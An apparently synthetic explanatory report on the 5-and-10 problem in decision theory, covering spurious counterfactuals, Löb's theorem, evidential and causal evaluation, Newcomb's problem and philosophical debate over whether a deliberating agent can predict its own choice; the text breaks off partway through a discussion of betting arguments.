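# Can an agent know which action is best before its decision procedure has run?

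## The question and the logic needed to follow it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the actions open to it, given what it believes and what it wants. The agent may be a person or a program a few lines long. In most of the theory, the agent chooses by working out how good each action would be and taking the best one. Its decision procedure is the process that takes in its beliefs and preferences and returns an action. A difficulty arises when the agent has beliefs about its own decision procedure, especially the belief that the procedure is a good one. An agent that reliably picks the best action seems able to reason that whatever it picks will be best, and so to hold a view about the answer before the procedure has run.

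The usual illustration is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent may take only one and cares only about how much money it ends up with, so it should take the $10. The 5-and-10 problem is the puzzle of an agent that instead takes the $5 because of its reasoning about its own choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, uses this problem as its central example of what goes wrong when an agent reasons about itself.

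### Three grounds for one belief

In this report, an optimality belief is the belief that one particular action has the highest utility of those available. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and in the example with the two bills it can be the dollar amount. The agent could come to believe that taking the $10 is best by comparing the actions, by assuming it, or by inferring it from its own reliability.

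An agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by comparing them works out that taking the ten leaves it with $10, that taking the five leaves it with $5, and that $10 is more than $5. Its belief that taking the ten is best is therefore the last step of its decision procedure. That belief depends on the bills, and would change if the five were replaced with a twenty.

An agent that assumes which action is best starts with that belief as a premise. The premise happens to be true here, so the agent does well. But a procedure that starts from "taking the $10 is best" can run without evaluating the $5, and the same procedure would wrongly select the $5 if it started from "taking the $5 is best". Such assumptions are harmless when they record an earlier comparison. For example, someone who worked out yesterday which train is faster doesn't need to work it out again today, because yesterday's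 comparison justifies the belief.

According to the argument from reliability, my procedure always returns the best action and it will return "take the $10", so taking the $10 is best. The argument is valid, but its second premise is weak. The agent usually learns what the procedure will return by letting it finish, and by then the procedure has already compared the actions. To use the argument earlier, the agent has to suppose an output, and the same reasoning would make any output it supposes look best. The wiki entry *5 and 10* describes an agent that supposes it will take the $5 and concludes that $5 must be the larger sum, because it knows it acts to get the most money. An online post on the same puzzle, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, states that a choice should not come to look wise merely because a wise agent made it, which is the rule this agent breaks.

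An agent's reliability is still good evidence for somebody else. If a friend who knows that you choose carefully watches you look into two envelopes and pocket one, she has good reason to think you took the better one, even though she hasn't seen inside either. Her inference depends on your having looked, so you cannot use it to avoid looking.

### What an onlooker can say and what the procedure can use

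The same point holds for programs, where it is easier to state exactly. Take a program that reads a list of numbers and returns the largest. An engineer can prove that its output is always the maximum by following its comparisons step by step. Suppose a colleague then deletes the comparisons to save time and has the program return an arbitrary number, citing her proof as the reason the output will still be the maximum. Her proof applies only to the old program, and the new one doesn't always return the maximum. When a procedure picks the best option because of the steps it runs, the fact that it picks the best cannot replace those steps.

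It is much less clear whether a procedure may contain the statement *alongside* its comparisons. There seems to be nothing wrong with an agent knowing something true about itself. Any trouble comes from how the agent uses that knowledge when it evaluates actions it will not take.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the two situations through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. Because he is outside the game, he can treat it as a function from button presses to results, and he need not think about himself. He optimizes by imagining different inputs and choosing the one with the best result. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her action is another fact about that environment, and in principle she could learn it as she learns other facts. She has no function to put inputs into, and since she takes only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to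 be better than the others.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises much the same difficulty for a deterministic procedure in a deterministic world. The procedure will select exactly one action. To compare that action with the rest, the agent needs counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if it took a given action, including one it will not take. Soares and Fallenstein held that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals, and much of what follows covers attempts to build one or do without one.

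### Expected utility, and a division by zero

When an agent is unsure what an action will lead to, the standard measure of the action is its expected utility. The agent divides the ways the world might be into states, exactly one of which obtains, and averages the utility of the action over the states, giving each state its probability as a weight:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is the action, the sum runs over the states S, and P(S if A) is the probability of S if the agent performs A.

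The "if A" matters because an act can change the chance of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he passes or fails, so he had better not study. He mistakenly assumes that studying doesn't change his chance of passing. For example, passing might have a utility of 10 and studying a utility of −1, and studying might raise the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.9. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8, and not studying has 0.5 × 10 = 5. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the older way to avoid the mistake, which is to require that the states in a decision table be independent of the acts. This rules out passing and failing as states, because they depend on whether the student studies.

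How should the agent read P(S if A)? A natural suggestion is conditional probability, the probability of the state given the action:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

The definition applies only when P(A) is not zero. If the agent in the bills example is already certain that it will take the $10, its probability for taking the $5 is 0, and so is its probability for taking the $5 and ending up with $5. The formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined rather than zero, so the agent has no value for the $5 to compare with the $10. An early optimality belief therefore prevents this comparison as soon as the agent is sure that it will act on the belief.

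One response is to keep the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, so that no action has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein grant that this helps in part but call it unsatisfactory. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of its actions and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. Every action now has a probability above zero, so every conditional value exists. But if the agent takes the best action, it has been struck by cosmic rays and would give up a good deal to have itself reset. The evaluation counts this malfunction against the best action, so the worse action may score higher. A conditional value can therefore be well defined and still reflect what would *explain* the agent's taking the action, when the agent wanted to know what the action would bring about.

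### Evidential and causal evaluation

Philosophers know that gap between explanation and consequence best from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this.

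| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In evidential decision theory, P(S if A) is the conditional probability P(S | A). The agent asks what it should expect, given that it has taken a particular action. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain the reasoning in an article in *The Philosophical Quarterly*: an agent that takes only the opaque box can expect about a million dollars, because the predictor in all likelihood foresaw the choice, while an agent that takes both can expect about a thousand. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

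Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. The predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does can change that. Let p be the probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so the agent should take both.

Several formulas give this result. In a 1972 letter, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probability of a state with the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, S would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978. David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts, weighting each hypothesis by its unconditional probability. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that uses diagrams of cause and effect. The agent cuts the arrows leading into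 the point that represents its action, sets that point to the action under evaluation, and follows the consequences forward. They call this a causal intervention.

The two sides have argued over Newcomb's problem ever since. Defenders of one box point out that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality and that the person who took one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both. We can analyze the choice between the two bills without settling this dispute, because nobody has predicted the choice and the evidential and causal values agree wherever both exist. If the agent is certain it won't take the $5, the evidential value of taking it is 0/0, but an intervention still gives the sensible answer that an agent made to take the $5 would have $5.

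The apparent success of causal evaluation here depends on a diagram in which the agent's action is a single point that one can set at will. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of the agent would show its action arising from many transistors or neurons, with no such point marked. The problem is worse when the agent is a program whose output follows from its code. If the program does not take the $5, then "The program takes the $5" is logically false, like a wrong sum, and anyone who reasons about it is reasoning about an impossibility. Demski and Garrabrant remark that most accounts of counterfactuals do not cover that case.

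### The "if" of logic

Agents that reason by formal proof commonly avoid counterfactuals and use a simpler "if" instead, called the material conditional. In this sense, "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q". It is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false, regardless of Q.

Logicians have a good reason to count a conditional as true whenever its antecedent is false. "If a number is divisible by 4, it is even" should be true of every number. For 3, both halves are false, and for 6, only the second half is true, so the general statement is true only if the conditional counts as true in both cases. The convention is harmless in mathematics because deriving a false conclusion from such a conditional would require first proving its antecedent, and a false antecedent can't be proved.

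If an agent in fact takes the $10 bill, the "if" of logic makes all three of these statements true: "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5", "if the agent takes the $5, it gets nothing", and "if the agent takes the $5, it gets a million dollars". They are true for the same reason, which is that the agent does not take the $5. They are useless as a guide to choice, and an agent that happened on one of them and acted on it could do badly. A spurious counterfactual is a conditional about an untaken action that is true, or provable, only because the agent does not take the action. A reader's comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, an online post, attributes the spurious counterfactuals of the 5-and-10 problem to using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals.

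Stalnaker's analysis offers a more refined "if". It counts "if P were so, Q would be so" as true when Q holds in the nearest possible world where P holds. This separates the three statements properly, as long as the agent takes the $5 in some possible world. If there is no such world, every conditional beginning "if the agent took the $5" counts as true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For a program whose choice follows from its code, the more refined conditional therefore fails in the same way as the crude one.

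### Proof, consistency and soundness

Some of the agents in this literature choose actions by searching for proofs. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a machine must be able to check whether a given line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of lines that all pass this check. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system for the whole numbers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, PA has a handful of axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if something holds of zero, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, it holds of all numbers.

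PA is a system about whole numbers, but we can use it to reason about agents because it can represent every computable function. A statement such as "this program returns 10" translates into a statement about numbers, and PA can often prove it. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so they can also be coded as numbers, and an arithmetical sentence can express that some number encodes a PA proof of A. This sentence is usually written □A and read as "A is provable".

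*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on AI safety, distinguishes "PA proves A" from □A. The first is our assertion, made from outside the system, that a proof exists, while the second is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear as a line in a proof inside PA. The same distinction holds between a fact that an onlooker knows about a procedure and a premise that the procedure can use.

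A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, since a contradiction implies anything. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* includes an exercise on the theory formed by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, this theory is also consistent, but its new axiom is false.

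### Why a theory cannot certify its own proofs

In his second incompleteness theorem of 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic, such as PA, cannot prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. Such a proof would offer little reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its consistency.

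Löb's theorem goes further. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability: is it provable? Martin Löb answered three years later with a general result:

If PA proves "□A → A", then PA proves A.

The arrow is the material conditional. Anyone who takes PA to be sound will accept "if A is provable in PA, then A" for every sentence A. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, PA itself proves this conditional only in the trivial case where it already proves A.

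The proof is short, and *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares it with Curry's paradox, a trick that seems to prove anything one likes, even that there is a Santa Claus. Take a sentence S that reads: "If S is true, there is a Santa Claus." Assume for the moment that S is true. Then what it states holds, and since its antecedent is our assumption, there is a Santa Claus. We have shown that *if* S is true, there is a Santa Claus. But that is S. So S is true, and there is a Santa Claus. Something is wrong with unrestricted talk of truth here, and arithmetic escapes because it cannot define truth for its own sentences. It can define provability, though, and Löb ran the argument with "provable" in the place of "true":

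1. Gödel's methods supply a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "□S → A".
2. Suppose that S is provable. Then "□S → A" is provable as well. The provability of S is itself provable, since PA can check a proof. Putting the two together, A is provable. PA can carry out this whole argument, so PA proves "□S → □A".
3. By hypothesis PA proves "□A → A". Joined to the previous step, this yields "□S → A".
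4. That conditional is equivalent to S, so PA proves S. Hence it also proves □S, and from □S and "□S → A" it proves A.

The proof uses the hypothesis only once, at the third step, to go from "A is provable" to "A". PA can carry out the other steps for any sentence, including false ones. If PA could also carry out the third step for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. Arbital's *Löb's theorem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics, calls this PA's problem of self-trust.

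Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let A be "0 = 1", and suppose PA proves its own consistency, which means it proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in PA. A material conditional is true when its antecedent is false, so PA would also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove 0 = 1.

Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself. It does not show that PA's proofs are unreliable, or that nobody can know they are reliable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, a conclusive argument for a system's consistency may well exist outside that system. For example, adding "PA is consistent" to PA as an axiom gives a stronger theory that proves PA's consistency in one line. This stronger theory cannot prove its own consistency, and adding a further axiom to assert it produces another theory with the same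 limitation. The theorems are also about formal theories. Whether they apply to human minds is much more controversial, but the puzzles about human deliberators do not depend on the answer.

The designer of a program that chooses by proving things in PA can state from outside that whatever the program proves about the two bills is true, but the program cannot have that statement as a general theorem. Take a single sentence, such as "taking this bill is best". If the program can prove that a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true, then by Löb's theorem it can already prove the sentence, though nobody has compared the bills. A program whose actions depend on what it proves can be in this position, and this is how it can come to prove that $5 is better than $10. Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to the theorem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research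 group to which Demski, Garrabrant, Soares and Fallenstein also belonged. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes his reason for giving a result from 1955 so much attention, which is that the theorem is a basic example of the self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

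## The money-optimizer who argues for five dollars

An agent can reason its way to the $5 without any formal proof. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, put the 5-and-10 problem as a short argument in ordinary language, and *5 and 10* gives it in the same form. A money-optimizer is an agent that always takes the option worth the most money. The agent reasons as follows:

1. I have to decide between $5 and $10.
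2. Suppose I take the $5.
3. I am a money-optimizer.
4. So if I take the $5, then $5 must be more money than $10.
5. So taking the $5 is the better alternative.
6. So I should take the $5.

Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3. If the agent always takes the larger sum and it takes the $5, then the $5 is the larger sum. But the agent also knows that $10 is more than $5, so its supposition has led to a contradiction. A mathematician would reject the supposition and conclude that the agent does not take the $5, but Nesov's agent keeps the supposition and stops believing that $10 is more than $5.

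The mistake is to use line 3 to find out which sum is larger. An agent is a money-optimizer only because it compares the sums and takes the larger one, so line 3 is true only if the agent makes that comparison. In this argument, the agent relies on line 3 instead of comparing the sums. It therefore takes whichever sum it happened to suppose first, so it is not a money-optimizer and line 3 is false.

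The error is obvious with two bills because everyone knows which is worth more. A reader of *demons from the 5 and 10verse*, an online post about people making the same mistake, replaced the dollar amounts with "decision A" and "decision B", whose values the agent doesn't know in advance. The argument then "proves" that whichever decision the agent makes is the better one.

An agent can make this mistake even after it has valued one action correctly. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes an example from Gary Drescher in which an agent has numbered actions and each action is worth its own number. The agent first considers action 7 and correctly values it at 7. It then supposes that it chooses action 6. Because it knows that it maximizes utility and that another action is worth 7, it infers that action 6 must be worth at least 7, when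 it is actually worth 6. The same reasoning would give a value of at least 7 to every action the agent considers afterwards.

### Two sealed envelopes

Suppose that one of two sealed envelopes holds $5 and the other holds $10. The agent cannot see inside. It believes that it picks the larger sum 95% of the time, whichever envelope it takes. Its expected value conditional on taking the left envelope is

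0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $5 = $9.75

and its expected value conditional on taking the right envelope is also $9.75. The premise therefore favours neither envelope. Without it, the agent would have valued each at $7.50, so the premise has raised both values by $2.25 and given the agent no reason to prefer one.

The envelopes hold $15 in total, so they cannot both be worth $9.75. When the agent supposes that it takes the left one, it expects to find $9.75 there and $5.25 in the right one. When it supposes that it takes the right one, it expects the reverse. Its estimate for the left envelope changes by $4.50 between the two suppositions, although the envelope's contents have not changed.

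If the agent has no other information, it must break the tie arbitrarily. It will then get the larger sum half the time and average $7.50. The 95% figure may apply to choices the agent makes after looking, but not to this one.

### When a good record is evidence

An onlooker who sees the agent look inside both envelopes and take the left one can use the 95% figure properly. She should value the left envelope at $9.75 and the right one at $5.25. You can be in the onlooker's position with your own past choices. If you had forgotten which of two options you chose last year, and someone you trust told you, you would have some reason to think the one you chose was better.

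A trained hunch can give the same kind of evidence before a choice. Suppose a clerk has handled sealed envelopes of coins for years. When she lifts two of them, she has a hunch about which is better. She can't explain it, but her records show that such hunches are right 95% of the time. If her hunch favours the left envelope, she should value it at $9.75 and the right one at $5.25, and take the left one without further comparison.

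Her belief is justified because the hunch has already occurred and responds to the envelopes' contents. If somebody had swapped the envelopes beforehand, her hunch would probably have favoured the right-hand one. The money-optimizer would still suppose that it takes the left envelope and conclude that the left is better.

The clerk's record supports the envelope her hunch favours, not whichever one she ends up taking. If she goes against the hunch and takes the right-hand envelope, she should expect $5.25. An agent can therefore have good grounds for believing an action is best before it has consciously weighed its options, provided that something sensitive to those options has already given an answer.

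### "I will never take $5"

The second version in *5 and 10* starts from a correct comparison. The agent considers statements of the form "if I take this action, my utility is y", where the "if" is the material conditional. It looks for the true statement with the highest y and takes the action named there. With the two bills, it may reason:

1. $10 is worth more than $5.
2. So I will never take the $5.
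3. So "I take the $5" is false.
4. A false statement implies anything, so "if I take the $5, my utility is y" is true for any y, however high.
5. So taking the $5 maximizes my utility, and I should take it.

The page's edit history on the Alignment Forum shows that it originally contained only this second version and that an editor added the money-optimizer later. The two arguments share a name and a conclusion but make different mistakes. The money-optimizer never compares the sums. The agent in the second version compares them correctly, predicts its own choice from the result, and then uses that prediction to produce a spurious counterfactual about the $5. Comparing the sums correctly doesn't prevent the error if the agent draws conclusions about its choice before it has chosen.

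Line 2 does not follow from line 1. The agent's rule is to take the action with the highest number in a true conditional, which need not be the action worth the most money. If the agent completes the argument and acts on it, it takes the $5 and line 2 is false. An agent that reaches only true conclusions about itself therefore can't complete the argument. This is why the entry warns that the danger depends on what the algorithm may deduce about itself. The argument also needs an upper limit on y, because without one there is no highest number to find.

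Reaching only true conclusions does not protect an agent from every argument of this kind. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that takes the $5 because of a valid proof.

### Explaining a choice and evaluating it

Hardly anyone would accept either argument about two bills. The mistake is more tempting when an action could have a hidden reason. Suppose a sensible professor considers slashing the tires of his own car. He thinks he would never do that without a good reason, so in the situation he is imagining, he must have had one. Perhaps he needed an excuse that nobody could question for missing an event he dreaded. In that situation, slashing the tires may have been wise. But if he slashed them today, with nothing to avoid, he would have to buy new tires and gain nothing.

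To put numbers on the professor's mistake, suppose new tires cost $600, and on one day in 10,000 he faces an event he would pay $2,000 to avoid. He slashes his tires on those days and no others. Before he checks his calendar, the value of slashing them today, conditional on his doing it, is $2,000 − $600 = $1,400. The value conditional on his leaving them alone is $0. The conditional values favour slashing, even though on 9,999 days out of 10,000 it would cost him $600 for nothing.

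Both actions have a probability above zero here, so the problem isn't division by zero, and being slightly unsure of his choice doesn't help him. Checking the calendar does help. Once he knows today is an ordinary day, slashing his tires has probability zero, so its conditional value is undefined. If he also allows for a small chance of acting out of character on an ordinary day, slashing them has the sensible value of −$600.

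A commenter on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an online discussion of the formal version, says the core of the puzzle is what the agent would be thinking in a world where it takes the $5. Nesov's agent explains that world by making $5 the larger sum, and the professor would explain it by a hidden reason. In *demons from the 5 and 10verse*, a person who wonders why she might take the $5 speculates that the $10 is counterfeit or poisoned. She can keep inventing such reasons until one persuades her.

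Abram Demski gave another example in the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018). Someone who knows that she is taking the $10 may be able to imagine taking the $5 only by imagining that she is blind. This absurd prediction is harmless because she takes the $10 anyway. But an agent that knows it is taking the $5 could make equally absurd predictions about the $10, and those would stop it from changing its mind. Demski thinks this is unlikely to happen to a human but can easily happen to a formal reasoner that treats itself as one more part of the world.

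It is less clear whether people make this mistake in ordinary life. The post about demons claims that they do so constantly, and gives bank runs and arms races as examples. One reader doubted that anybody in history had taken $5 over $10 because of such reasoning. The examples don't settle the matter, because fear of what other people will do can explain a bank run even if nobody infers that an action is good from the fact that they would take it.

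### Would taking the $5 refute the premise?

Another comment on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that "I am a money-optimizer" is an empirical claim, which the agent tests whenever it acts. An agent that takes $5 over $10 learns that it isn't a money-optimizer. So when an agent supposes that it takes the $5, it should give up line 3 of Nesov's argument and keep the arithmetic.

How far this answers the argument depends on how much the agent trusts itself. Suppose that the agent can see both bills but allows a chance of 1 in 1,000 that it has confused them, so that the bill that looks like $5 is really the $10. Suppose it also believes that it takes the bill that is *really* larger with a certain reliability, whether or not it has confused them. If it takes the bill that looks like $5, there are two possible explanations: it read the bills correctly and chose badly, or it confused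 them and chose well. With a reliability of 95%, the probability of the first is 0.999 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and that of the second is 0.001 × 0.95, or about 0.001. A bad choice is some fifty times likelier, and the bill is worth little more than $5. The result changes as the agent's trust in itself grows:

| Reliability the agent assumes | Value of taking the bill that looks like $5 | Value of taking the bill that looks like $10 |
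|---|---|---|
| 95% | $5.09 | $10.00 |
| 99.9% | $7.50 | $10.00 |
| 99.999% | $9.95 | $10.00 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The objection is therefore sound for an agent that is moderately confident in itself. As its confidence rises, the agent becomes more willing to doubt what it sees than to doubt its judgment, and at 100% confidence it values the two bills equally, as it did the two envelopes.

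These figures rest on the same odd assumption that misled the money-optimizer, that the agent's reliability is independent of whether it has read the bills correctly. A real agent takes the larger bill because it reads them, and if it had confused them, it would probably take the smaller one. On that more realistic assumption, taking the bill that looks like $5 is no evidence of confusion, so the value of taking it is 0.999 × $5 + 0.001 × $10 = $5.005 at any reliability below 100%.

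An agent that holds the premise fixed cannot use the objection. This can easily happen with a program, because "this program returns the larger sum" may be a theorem about its code, and a program that has proved the theorem will not treat it as a hypothesis to test. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* questions a similar fixed belief in a theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which an agent evaluates an option by asking what would follow if the theory recommended it. Schwarz asks why the agent must remain certain, under every supposition, that it follows the theory. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses the option, since such agents could exist.

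Under Schwarz's suggestion, an agent considering the $5 bill would suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes the $5. That kind of agent need not be a money-optimizer, so the agent has no reason to conclude that $5 is more than $10. But it still has to decide what else is true of that kind of agent. If it imagines somebody who takes the $5 under threat, it will again give the $5 a value that has nothing to do with its own situation.

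Shmi, a commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's post, took the objection further. In Shmi's view, anyone who took the $5 would be a different agent, so an agent that examines its own algorithm and sees that it takes the $10 can stop there. Nesov replied that the examination is pointless unless its result can affect the decision, and that the agent needs a response ready in case it finds that it takes the $5. Shmi's proposal also requires the algorithm to have some way of arriving at the $10 other than examining itself. An algorithm that only found out what it would do and then did it could take either bill and still be following its instructions.

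### Does causal evaluation avoid the argument?

Causal decision theory seems to avoid the argument, because a causal intervention cuts the link from the amounts to the choice. Yudkowsky gives this answer to Drescher's example. The values of the actions normally help determine the choice, so an intervention that sets the choice to action 6 doesn't change them, and action 6 is still worth 6. If we *observed* the agent choosing action 6 over action 7, we could infer that it had found action 6 better, but we can't infer this from the intervention. Yudkowsky adds that the intervention may be needed to stop an infinite regress, in which the agent models its own output to decide what to output. He suggests that this is why decisions use such counterfactuals.

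Drescher agreed that this avoids the mistake. He replied that he had meant his example to show more generally that anyone who reasons about a supposed action must specify what to hold fixed, and that different specifications give different meanings of "if". The causal agent values the $5 correctly because its diagram already marks the amounts as fixed. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it is very hard to write an algorithm that finds the right diagram for itself.

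Cutting the link also fails to remove conclusions that the agent has already drawn from a prediction of its choice. Take the agent with the sealed envelopes again, and suppose it thinks that it will probably take the left one, with a probability of 0.8. Given its belief that it is right 95% of the time, the probability that the left envelope holds the $10 is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

In a causal evaluation, the agent uses this probability for both options, so it values the left envelope at $8.85 and the right one at $6.15. If it expects to go left because of a trained hunch, preferring the left envelope may be reasonable. But if it expects to go left only out of habit, that envelope looks better for no good reason. The agent then becomes surer that it will go left, which makes the left envelope look better still. Causal evaluation doesn't correct this, because the mistake is in the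 probabilities the agent starts with.

Another response is to keep the inference from choice to value but restrict its use. Suppose a second agent with the same decision procedure faces the same choice. When the first agent considers action 6, it may assume that action 6 came out best in order to predict that the second agent will choose it too. It then discards that assumption before it evaluates the outcome. For this to work, the agent needs an exact rule about which conclusions it may carry from the assumption into its evaluation. One candidate is to evaluate the $5 by imagining an altered copy of the agent that simply takes it, since the original's good judgment is then no evidence about the copy's choice.

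## A deliberator who is sure she will choose rationally

The money-optimizer trusted its own judgment and never compared the bills, but such trust can also cause trouble for someone who does compare them. Suppose a woman may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. She knows what she wants and what she believes, and she is certain that she will choose rationally. Taking the $10 is the rational choice, so she can conclude that she will take it. Her reasoning is valid and her conclusion is true. But she has reached it before choosing, and some philosophers hold that a person who knows what she is going to do has nothing left to decide.

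On one view, an onlooker can predict what a person will do, but the person can't predict it herself while she is deciding. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), connects this view with Immanuel Kant, who thought that we can regard an action either as a natural event with causes or as something a person does freely. Kant did not quite conclude that people cannot predict their own choices. The best-known defender of that conclusion is Isaac Levi, who answered Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007).

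### How the inferior options drop out

Frederic Schick argued in 1979 that a person who knew her own beliefs and desires, and knew that she would act on them rationally, could deduce her choice in advance. He concluded that nobody can know all of this about herself while the choice is still open. Levi turned the thought into an argument about the rules of choice. He calls an option admissible if the rules of rational choice permit it, and he calls something a serious possibility for a person if her full beliefs do not rule it out. With the two bills, the argument runs:

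1. She is certain that she will take an admissible option.
2. Only taking the $10 is admissible.
3. So she is certain that she will not take the $5.
4. An option is available to her only if her taking it is a serious possibility for her.
5. So taking the $10 is her only available option.
6. So the rule "choose the best available option" excludes nothing.

In every choice she faced, all the inferior options would drop out, and the rule would permit everything that was left. Levi objects that a rule of choice must at least sometimes narrow down the available options, or it gives no guidance.

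Line 4 relies on what he calls the weak thesis, that every option must remain a serious possibility for a person while she is deliberating. Rabinowicz had stated it as the thesis that she does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. Levi prefers his wording because something can have probability 0 and still be possible. For example, if someone tossed a fair coin forever, the share of heads might never settle at one half, although the probability of that is 0. The difference doesn't matter when the options are just two bills.

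Since Levi accepts the weak thesis and insists that the rule must sometimes exclude something, the woman has to give up line 1. She may not assume, while she is deliberating, that she will choose rationally. She may still believe that she will choose rationally next week, and her friends may believe that her choice today will be rational.

We lose less by giving up line 1 than one might expect. Game theorists commonly assume that every player knows that all the players, herself included, are rational. Rabinowicz reports a later proposal by Schick that each player need only believe that the *others* are rational, and so on for beliefs about beliefs. A player can work out her best move without assuming that she will make it, but she may need to assume that she will choose well later. Suppose she can stop a game now and collect 9, or continue in the hope that her partner also continues, in which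 case she will choose between 10 and 0. She should continue only if she expects to pick the 10.

Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects several steps of the argument. He doubts line 1 on different grounds, arguing that a rational person has limited evidence of her own rationality and shouldn't be certain of it. He also points out that she can be certain she will choose an admissible option without knowing which option that is. She deliberates to find out, and until she finishes, the inferior options are still serious possibilities for her. An ideal reasoner would see the answer at once, but then she wouldn't deliberate at all. Finally, he objects to the meaning of "available" in line 4, because someone who is certain that she will order the red wine is still *able* to order the white.

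Line 2 supports his objections. To know that only the $10 is admissible, the woman has to compare the bills, and at that stage the rule excludes the $5. Applying the rule again to what was left would exclude nothing, but that doesn't make the first application useless. Levi could answer that her beliefs commit her to line 3 from the start, whether or not she has worked it out, so the $5 was never available. The argument therefore has most force against a reasoner who instantly believes everything that follows from her beliefs, and much less against a person who needs time to think.

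### A bet on one's own choice

Levi and Wolfgang Spohn also defend a stronger thesis, which Spohn put forward in 1977. They hold that a deliberating agent should have no probabilities at all for the options she is choosing among. She should not be certain that she will take the $10, or even think it 70% likely. Hájek calls the probability that a deliberating agent gives to taking an option an "option credence", where a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability.

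The main arguments for the strong thesis use a standard way of measuring belief. Suppose a bet pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and you are equally willing to buy or sell it for 70 cents. Your betting rate for rain is the price divided by the prize, 0.7, which we can take as your probability for rain.

Now offer the woman with the two bills a bet that costs $7.99 and pays $8 if she takes the $10. She has four ways to act:

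| | Takes the $10 | Takes the $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the bet | $10.01 | −$2.99 |
| Refuses the bet | $10.00 | $5.00 |

She does best by buying the bet and taking the $10. The same is true at any price below $8, so her betting rate for taking the $10 is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will take the $10. Levi extends this to cases where several options tie for best, in which she should pay anything up to the full prize for a bet that she will take one of them. So an agent who has option credences, and bets by them, ends up certain that she will choose rationally, even if she began with no opinion. By the weak thesis, her inferior options then no longer count as options, and the rule of choice excludes nothing. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has option credences.

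Spohn's version uses bets on the inferior option. Suppose a bet costs $10 and pays $16 if the woman takes the $5. If she buys it and takes the $5, she ends up with $11 instead of $10, so she should do that. A second bet costs $5 and pays $8 if she takes the $5. Buying it and taking the $5 would leave her with $8, so she should refuse the bet and take the $10. The price is 62.5% of the prize in both bets. If they were bets on rain, she would buy both or neither, depending on whether she thought rain more than 62.5% likely. When she bets on her own act, only the size of the gain matters, so her willingness to bet doesn't reveal a probability.

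### Whether the bets measure belief

Rabinowicz finds a gap in each argument. In Spohn's, the woman should buy the $10 bet only if she is sure that she will later take the $5. If she bought it and then took the $10, she would end up with nothing. The argument therefore assumes she is certain of her own rationality, which the weak thesis rules out if she can work out what is rational.

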